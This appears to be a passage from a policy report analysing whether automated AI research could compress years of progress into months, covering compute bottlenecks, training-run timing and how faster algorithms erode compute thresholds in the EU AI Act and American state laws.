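Automation could make AI progress much faster even if r is below 1. Adding a very large workforce would raise the pace at once, and the pace could stay high for some time while the feedback loop faded. This one-off speed-up differs from a runaway loop, in which the pace keeps rising after the initial jump.

Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7, and they suppose that full automation cuts the doubling time of AI software from six months to one. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times better in less than a year, even though progress slows throughout. They think this is perhaps similar to a year of improvement in frontier AI today, when developers also keep adding chips, but AI systems would already be as good as expert researchers.

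The gain would be larger if the supply of chips kept growing too. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that automation speeds up progress even without a runaway loop, and gives a way to calculate the speed-up. When r is below 1, each improvement from outside the loop, such as one from new chips, produces a further improvement r times as large, which produces another r times as large as that, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − r) times the original improvement, or twice as much at r = 0.5 and five times as much at r = 0.8. Automated researchers would also multiply faster than human ones, since their number grows with the supply of chips. Davidson combines the two effects and makes a quick best guess that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, total progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

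Estimates for the first year can be much higher. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post apparently written by an AI system, cites a calculation of 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with r at 0.7 and no additional chips. It attributes the calculation to a technical note on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. This second-hand account deserves little weight by itself, but the figure is compatible with Davidson's because his calculator gives the lasting speed-up, whereas the note covers the year in which the jump in labour has its greatest effect. If software is half of normal progress, software would have to average about seven times today's pace to produce 3.5 years of progress in one year. A loop that began at fifteen or twenty times today's pace and then slowed could do that.

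The first-year result depends heavily on the size of the initial jump, for which most of the evidence is intuition. AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an AI company with 200,000 automated researchers, each as good as the best human and fifty times as fast. It estimates this company's advantage over a normal one by comparing the normal company with an imaginary one whose staff are severely slowed down. The argument is that anyone who thinks such a slowdown would cripple a company should expect a large gain in the other direction. The best guess is about twentyfold, with tenfold as roughly the minimum. The comparison works only if labour limits progress as much at the top of the range as at the bottom, and a company that already has plenty of researchers may gain less from adding more.

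Part of the jump will also have happened before full automation. METR estimates that Anthropic already improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, which suggests that AI is now making some of the easier discoveries. The jump at full automation would then be smaller relative to the months just before it than relative to a company that used no AI.

Partial automation could even lead to self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the point at which AI systems can accelerate progress without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Citing their work, Chan and colleagues judge that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached this threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

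### How likely a large compression is

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, combines the initial jump and the later feedback in one simulation. It begins when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The number of chips stays fixed. Because the important quantities are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times with different values for three of them:

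- The initial jump makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. These figures include an adjustment for the limited supply of chips.
- Software can still become between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. The chance of three years of progress in four months, which is closer to the wording of premise 3, is about 40%. A "year of progress" here includes the contribution of new chips at recent rates. The simulation has no new chips, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

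The inputs are weaker than the precise odds might suggest. One source for the initial jump is a survey of five researchers. When asked directly how much faster progress would become, they gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. When they estimated each part of the speed-up separately, the average was 14. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate of the distance to the limits of software involves a good deal of guesswork. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

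The simulation leaves out pauses for people to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks, all of which would slow progress. It also leaves out new chips and the possibility that AI discovers an entirely different approach, which would speed it up. Other forecasters disagree in both directions. Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold, whereas Davidson and Houlden give only about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast of the *AI 2027* scenario. Davidson and Houlden's odds all apply only if AI research has been fully automated. The chance of a three-year compression by any given date is therefore lower than 60%, unless full automation by that date is certain or partial automation is enough to cause it.

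## What could hold the acceleration back

Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments, time and data to train new models, and people to do any tasks they could not. If one of these stayed scarce, millions of automated researchers might speed up progress only a little. Premise 3 would then fail even if AI systems took over AI research.

### Chips for experiments

AI researchers mostly find out what works by trying it. To test a new training method, they have to train a model with it and compare the result with the old method. These trials use experiment compute, the computing power a company spends on testing ideas rather than on the final training run. Automation would multiply the researchers without adding chips, so they could produce ideas faster than the company could test them.

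Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the speed of software progress.
- K is compute and L is research labour.
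- α (alpha) sets the weight of compute relative to labour.
- ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other.

If ρ is above 0, compute and labour are substitutes, so a company with enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips eventually stops helping, just as a second baker helps in a bakery with one oven but a fiftieth would have nothing to do.

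Suppose compute and labour have equal weight (α = 0.5), both start at 1, and the chips stay fixed while labour grows without limit. With ρ = −0.2, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because a negative power turns a very large number into a very small one. That leaves 0.5 inside the brackets, and raising it to the power of 1/ρ, or −5, gives 32. Progress could never be more than 32 times as fast as at the start, however many researchers joined. With ρ = −0.5, the power is −2 and the maximum is 4 times the starting speed.

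| Research labour | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 900 times | 30 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 times | 71 | 14 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 4 |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses the 900-fold increase, and the 5,000-fold one corresponds to 4,000 human researchers giving way to 20 million automated ones.

The table doesn't account for improvements becoming harder to find, which would also cause a company near its ceiling to start slowing down. If new chips account for half of ordinary progress, making three years of progress in four months would require software to improve about 18 times as fast as today. At ρ = −0.2 that takes about 37,000 times as much labour, and at ρ = −0.5 no amount of labour would be enough.

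Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. Davidson gives a range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit software progress to between about 2 and 100 times its current speed. Researchers at Epoch AI, whose argument he is answering, cited a value of about −0.4 for American manufacturing. If AI research worked the same way, the limit would be about six times the current speed.

### What AI companies' spending shows

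Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the same quantity from data on staff, wages, compute use and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that decade. A company that can easily replace staff with chips would respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that can't would keep the ratio roughly the same. Whitfill and Wu express this response as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

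The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers, was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second estimate replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its biggest models, because a test on a small model may be a poor guide to a very large one. This estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

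The estimates point in opposite directions because a unit of compute became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If they bought so much more compute because its unit price fell, that suggests compute can replace other inputs. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as they became relatively expensive, which suggests that nothing else can replace them.

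If compute and research labor are complements, Whitfill and Wu's model rules out a software explosion unless improvements become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

Their data cannot show which version is right. They had no data on research compute over time, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, although this is one of the two inputs they were studying. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Part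 of the gap may come from different definitions of training.

Davidson had rejected the argument about frontier-sized experiments a few months earlier. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which suggests that researchers learn a lot from smaller tests. Better software also reduces the compute each test needs, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run more and more experiments on models of a given capability.

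A fixed supply of chips could slow progress even if AI automates research, because some improvements, such as the transformer, work best in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that pretraining algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. The paper suggests that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If the chip supply were fixed, automated researchers might look for methods that suit small runs instead.

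Davidson gives other reasons to distrust the estimates from manufacturing. Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. When eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, the median answer was six times.

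He concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, largely because he finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible. That reasoning relies on an intuition about how fast progress could become, which is the point in dispute. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software gains could multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on the same chips. If he is wrong and chips tightly constrain progress, legal limits on compute would also be more effective.

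### Training runs that take months

The equation for r, the returns to research effort, treats progress as continuous, with each gain immediately speeding up the next. In practice, developers improve their models in rounds. They must design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of one round the generation time.

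Suppose each round of improvement doubles the quality of the software. If every round takes six months, quality grows fourfold every year. If the first takes six months, the second three, the third a month and a half and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. Ord proves that quality can grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. If rounds have any minimum length, this cannot happen, however large the gain per round.

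A minimum time for each feedback loop seems very likely. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the software around itself, to months for better pretraining and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of gains soon, because they improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

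This argument counts against the most extreme forecasts but leaves premise 3 possible. Ord sketches a course in which progress speeds up while rounds shorten from human to machine pace, then continues at a fast but steady rate and eventually levels off. If AI made everything ten times as fast and the pace then stopped rising, the world would still get a decade of progress each year. To keep that pace, a developer that needed three months per round would have to gain two and a half years' worth of progress each time, though it could also improve a model between rounds through further training or better tools. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said he thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely but credible.

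### Tasks and data that AI cannot supply

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that research progress can keep accelerating while people still do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. Amdahl's law seems to imply a stricter condition, that progress cannot keep accelerating until AI does all of the work.

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research each chip produces on those tasks. If only the output per chip improved, automated work would become abundant, but the tasks that still need humans would hold up progress. If only the share of tasks grew, the same chips would be spread over more work, leaving less computing power for each task. A lasting acceleration needs both to improve fast enough.

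Tadepalli measures the share of tasks AI can do using METR's time horizon and the lengths of the 96 tasks behind it. By this estimate, each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only humans could do before, more than three times the rate needed. Output per chip exceeds its minimum by much less. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the minimum is 2. Tadepalli then ran a simulation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and 49% of the runs led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

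The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training, so the 49% would be lower if chips were a serious limit. It measures research effort by staff growth alone, although r is lower when estimates include compute. It also assumes that the tasks that take people longest are the hardest for AI. Choosing a research direction may take an expert ten minutes, yet Anthropic's AI models did badly at this in cases where its researchers had chosen well.

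AI systems that do research may also run out of easy discoveries sooner than people do. METR had AI agents try to speed up NanoGPT training, a public project in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence.

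Even very productive agents may improve only some parts of the process. If two steps each use half the compute in a training run and AI eliminates nearly all the compute needed for one of them, the run still needs at least half its original compute. Progress would come in spurts that stop whenever AI runs out of improvements to the parts it is good at.

Researchers disagree about whether data will be an obstacle. Filtering poor text out of the pretraining data seems to bring a one-time gain, but AI systems could probably help build the practice tasks that developers use later in training. Those tasks work best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Ord points out that performance may plateau in fields without such checks, even with unlimited compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad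 one. AI might make years of progress at coding in a few months without comparable progress at work that is harder to grade.

### Whether today's loop can sustain itself

AI systems already help to build their successors, but people disagree about when to call this recursive self-improvement. A METR note collects the competing definitions. Some people use the term for any feedback at all. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which means the growth rate itself has to keep rising. By his standard, evidence that AI writes most of a company's code is not enough.

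Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and test for self-sustaining acceleration instead. The test multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- **Returns to research:** this is r. They set it at 1, because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
- **Algorithms to capability:** how much better AI becomes when algorithms improve. They use 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
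- **Capability to research:** how much research effort increases when AI becomes better. They found almost no evidence on this.

Given the first two values, the third has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

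The actual effect appears to be smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been roughly ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

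This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as another estimate in the same paper suggests, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

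The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So an average since early 2025 could understate what each new point is worth today. METR concludes that the evidence for the bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

### The slower loops through chips

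AI could also speed up its own development by improving the supply of chips. There are three loops, which differ mainly in how long one round takes:

| Loop | What AI improves | What each round has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Experiments and training runs, from seconds to months |
| Chip design | The performance of each chip | Manufacturing and installation, usually years |
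| Chip production | The number of chips | New factories, equipment and power, usually years |

New chip designs can use existing factories, so the design loop should be quicker than the production loop. But a design that needs a new way of printing circuits could take decades.

Both chip loops are slow, but they could raise the ceiling on the software loop. In the CES formula, doubling compute and labour together doubles the speed, so twice as many chips would raise a ceiling from 32 to 64. World AI computing capacity already doubles about every seven months, according to an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. A software explosion that stalled for lack of compute could therefore resume later, at a pace that depends on construction.

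Politics may slow data-centre construction. *The Economist* counted at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### The data that could settle the dispute

AI companies hold most of the missing evidence. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulation runs in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

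Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models. To find out how far researchers can replace compute, a company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, but that would be expensive. It could more cheaply ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would help almost as much as doubling both, compute is probably not the main limit.

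Ord wants frontier companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models are trained on tasks with checkable answers. Companies may not want to share such details. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment and published only the totals from its ratings of 378 kinds of research task.

Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will or won't explode, because the feedback loop may strengthen or weaken later. He suggests also tracking how the strength of the feedback is changing, and how quickly and how far each round of the loop can shorten.

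## Computing-power thresholds under faster algorithms

Of the three governance targets, training compute is the one whose sensitivity to faster research is easiest to calculate.

### What a threshold does in law

A compute threshold is a first filter. Most AI models are too weak to cause large-scale harm, and regulators cannot examine every model closely. Lawmakers therefore choose a number that is easy to check, so that regulators can look harder at the few models above it. The developers of those models may have to notify the authorities, run safety tests or report accidents. Heim and Koessler argue that the safeguards a model needs should then depend on the test results rather than the compute figure. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the same method, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create.

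Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. Providers can contest the presumption by showing that a model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

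These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The threshold is still 10^25 in the text as of that date, which is on the *Article 51* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

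American states chose a number ten times as high:

| Law | Training compute | Start | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | August 2025 | Notify, evaluate, reduce systemic risk, report incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | January 2026 | Publish safety information, report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents |

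California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 also set a federal threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*).

### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler give six reasons for choosing training compute. It tracks capability, because models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. It is easy to calculate from the number of chips and how long they ran. It is hard to dodge, since a developer using a given method cannot cut compute without getting a weaker model, but could quite easily train a model to do badly on a particular test. Companies can estimate it before training starts, because they plan large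 runs carefully. Cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments.

With faster algorithms, operations would be just as easy to count, and cloud providers could still confirm the total. But a given number of operations would produce a more capable model every year, so the total would become a steadily worse measure of danger. Compute is already only loosely connected to risk, because it is related to prediction error, error to capability and capability to risk, and none of these relations is exact. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk for this reason. The problem already exists with specialised biological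 models, which need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data.

### How fast the number loses its meaning

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model whose training took 10^26 operations. If training efficiency doubles every d months, the compute needed for the same capability after t months is:

C = 10^26 × 2^(−t/d)

With the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use, training efficiency doubles about 2.7 times in a year, a gain of roughly 6.3 times. The same capability then needs about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is already below the Californian and New York thresholds but still above the EU's. If automated research achieves three years of such progress in one, efficiency doubles eight times, a 256-fold gain. The same capability then needs about 4 × 10^23 operations, which is below all three thresholds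 and about one twenty-fifth of the EU's. These figures are calculated from an assumed trend, not observed.

Other estimates of the doubling time are longer. Epoch AI's central estimate for language models is about eight months, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate of nine months. Forethought's estimate is six months, which allows for improvements that Epoch's figure leaves out.

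| Doubling time of training efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years' progress | Months until the need falls below 10^25, at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 | 15 |
| 6 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 |
| 9 months | 4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 30 |

If three years of progress happened in one, the months in the last column would shrink to between 5 and 10, so the conclusion does not depend on Chan and colleagues' fast figure. But it fails at the slow end of Epoch's range of doubling times, which is 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, the capability would still need about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after three years' progress.

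The trend cannot continue forever. A requirement of 10^26 operations would fall to a single operation after about 86 halvings, which would take 32 years at one halving every 4.5 months. Progress must stop long before then, because a model has to process its training data. Nobody knows how little computing power would be enough. After six years on the same trend, the model that once needed 53,000 A100 chips for ten weeks would need one A100 for about eight weeks, which is hard to believe for a model with broad knowledge.

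Erosion may also slow well before the floor. Reproducing an old capability with better methods takes smaller and smaller runs, and in smaller runs pretraining algorithms seem to improve by only about 1.5-fold a year, according to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, the compute needed would take more than five and a half years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25. Even if progress were three times as fast, it would take nearly two years. But these estimates cover only pretraining, and developers now get much of their improvement from later stages.

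### Cheaper models and stronger models

A developer can use an efficiency gain to train an equally good model for less money or a better model with the same chips. Forethought cites the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly an example of the first. Both happen at once across the industry, and they affect a threshold differently.

Cheaper training lets more people reach a capability that only a few companies used to have. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the $70 million run would cost about $11 million after a year of progress at the 4.5-month rate and about $270,000 after three. At that point, a developer would need about 200 A100 chips for ten weeks instead of 53,000. The amount of computation a dollar buys also doubles roughly every two years as chips get cheaper. The number of new developers would also depend on data and expertise, but the price of compute would no longer keep out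 a university department or a small criminal group.

Meanwhile, the leading companies would keep using all the chips they can get. After a 256-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a training run of 10^26 operations would produce a model that would have needed about 2.6 × 10^28 operations with the old methods. A regulator who looked only at the compute figure could not distinguish this model from one trained with 10^26 operations and the old methods.

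Faster algorithms would stop regulators from using a compute threshold to catch every dangerous model, because that works only while dangerous capabilities need more compute than the threshold. In the example above, this stops being true for the American laws within a year, even without any acceleration. Regulators could still mostly rely on a threshold to identify the leading developers. If all developers get better methods at about the same time, the company with the largest training run still tends to have the strongest model.

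To keep identifying only the leading developers, regulators would have to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Otherwise it would soon cover many ordinary firms. Heim and Koessler suggest that a law could raise the threshold automatically by setting it at, for example, a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. They also think the AI Act leans towards this approach, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which change over time. But a threshold that rises with the leading models would stop covering less advanced models that are still dangerous. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after the leaders have trained something ten times as capable.

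Efficiency gains are therefore a reason to lower the threshold, so that it stays at the same level of capability, but also a reason to raise it, so that small developers don't face duties designed for large ones. Lawmakers can avoid choosing by using two thresholds, requiring a brief notification above the lower one and expensive safety work above the higher one. Heim and Koessler support the general principle of attaching stricter requirements to higher thresholds.

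Another possible fix is to count "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. A run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations with methods 6.3 times as efficient would count as about 10^26. Companies can do this internally, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now. Experts disagree about which performance test to use, the result is known only after training, and checking it may require a company to reveal secret methods. Faster research would make that last problem worse, because more of a model's strength would come from recent, secret methods.

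The largest training run doesn't always produce the strongest model, as o1-mini showed. Even when regulators know who leads, EU rules don't cover every model. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the AI Act generally excludes internal research models and testing before a model goes on sale. During a fast acceleration, a company's best model might spend months improving its successor before the company sold either.

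### Gains made after training

A count of training compute also leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite research indicating that these can be worth 5 to 20 times as much compute. At the upper end, a capability that once needed 10^26 operations would need only 5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold even without any progress in pretraining. Forethought cites rare single improvements worth about 100 times as much compute in particular domains.

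How much of this a law captures depends on which compute it counts. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because later training usually took about 1% as much compute and never more than 14% in any large model they knew of. The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also include compute for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, and California counts later training too. The broader count suits current practice better, because developers have put far more resources into the later stages since reasoning models appeared in late 2024 (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

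Goemans and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, are more concerned with improvements that no count of training compute could include. They describe three ways to get more out of a finished model:

- **More inference compute.** With a new technique for combining many attempts at a problem, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
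- **Better surrounding software.** Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a software flaw that nobody had known about. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code.
- **Restricted assets.** A government could connect a model to classified data or weapons expertise that the developer never had and so could not test with.

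These improvements take little computing power compared with pretraining, and once someone publishes a good recipe for the surrounding software, anyone can use it. They can also arrive long after a regulator has looked at the model. An open-weight model below the threshold might look harmless on release, and other people might find out a year later how to make it dangerous. If AI systems were searching for such recipes, the discovery could take a month instead of a year.

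Heim and Koessler point out, however, that some of these techniques work better on larger models, so the leaders benefit too. They also doubt that such techniques would let a small model catch up with one trained on far more compute. Goemans and colleagues accept that extra inference can replace training compute only within limits, and they want to add other kinds of regulation while keeping rules about models. The benchmark results they cite cover particular tests and do not show that a small model can do everything a large one can. Still, the safety margin Heim and Koessler suggest, about ten times below the level where danger begins, would not cover a twentyfold gain.

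### How long it takes to change a threshold

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating, and more often if algorithms start to improve faster. No government checks its thresholds nearly that often.

The EU has the quicker legal procedure. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so. The Commission must first draft the act and consult national experts. After it adopts the act, Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the member states' governments three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.

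In practice, deciding whether to change the threshold has taken much longer than the procedure for changing it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that many people already considered the number outdated and that the Commission would present its plans to member states that September. In February 2026, the Commission's list of priorities for the year included a review of the threshold and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.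 The threshold had not changed by the end of July.

The delay comes partly from disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. Someone worried about dangerous models that take little computing power to train would want a lower one. Human researchers have already greatly reduced the computing power needed for a given capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Forethought estimates elsewhere, a capability that needed 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 would have needed only about 6 × 10^23 by July 2026. Faster research would widen the gap between the two camps, but it would not help the Commission decide which is right.

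California's threshold is set by statute, so changing it requires a new law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. A bill that followed the first review would normally take effect in January 2028.

Even the shortest of these delays would matter if algorithms improved three times as fast. The gains below again assume a doubling time of 4.5 months at today's pace:

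| Delay | Efficiency gain meanwhile, at today's pace | Efficiency gain meanwhile, at triple pace |
|---|---|---|
| EU objection period, 3 months | 1.6-fold | 4-fold |
| EU objection period if extended, 6 months | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| One year between Californian reviews | 6.3-fold | 256-fold |

The EU procedure looks workable at today's pace if the Commission uses it. At triple pace, an act based on accurate figures could be out of date by a factor of 16 when it entered into force. Lawmakers could instead write a formula into the law that lowered the threshold automatically as measured efficiency rose. This would remove the delay, but in the example it would lower the threshold to 4 × 10^23 operations, which would cover anyone training a model for a few hundred thousand dollars. Regulators would then need either many more staff or much lighter duties.

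### Counting a company's total compute

A more promising reply is to look at all the compute a company uses for research instead of single training runs. If a shortage of chips limits AI research, a company's progress depends on that total, which includes thousands of experiments before a final run. If experiments take about 90% of the total, as one estimate for OpenAI suggests, a company whose final run used 10^25 operations would have used about 10^26 altogether. Automated researchers need chips too, so a company could use enormous amounts of compute running them to find a method that made its final run small.

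Rules of this kind have some precedent. Besides setting a threshold for models, the revoked American order required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity, whatever the owner used them for. Goemans and colleagues recommend supplementing rules for models with rules for whole companies and for cloud services.

A company's total compute is also much harder to change within months than the efficiency of a training run. This stability would help regulators most if research depends on chips. If automated researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, a company could go through several generations of models while its compute stayed the same, and regulators would learn least from the total when progress was fastest. The total would still have some value, since chips limit how many automated researchers a company can run. Regulators would know which companies to watch, but not how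 capable their models had become, and they would miss small developers who reproduce older capabilities with little compute.

Regulators would need information that a training threshold lets them ignore. They would have to count the chips a company owns and those it rents from cloud providers in different countries, including through subsidiaries and contractors. Cloud providers could confirm what they rent out, but a company with its own data centres has no outside supplier to check against.

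Regulators would also have to separate the computing power a company uses for research from what it uses to serve customers. A company with hundreds of millions of users may run more chips than a rival that does nothing but research. A model writing code uses chips in much the same way whether it works for a customer or for the company's own research team, so regulators would have to rely on the company's records to tell the two apart.

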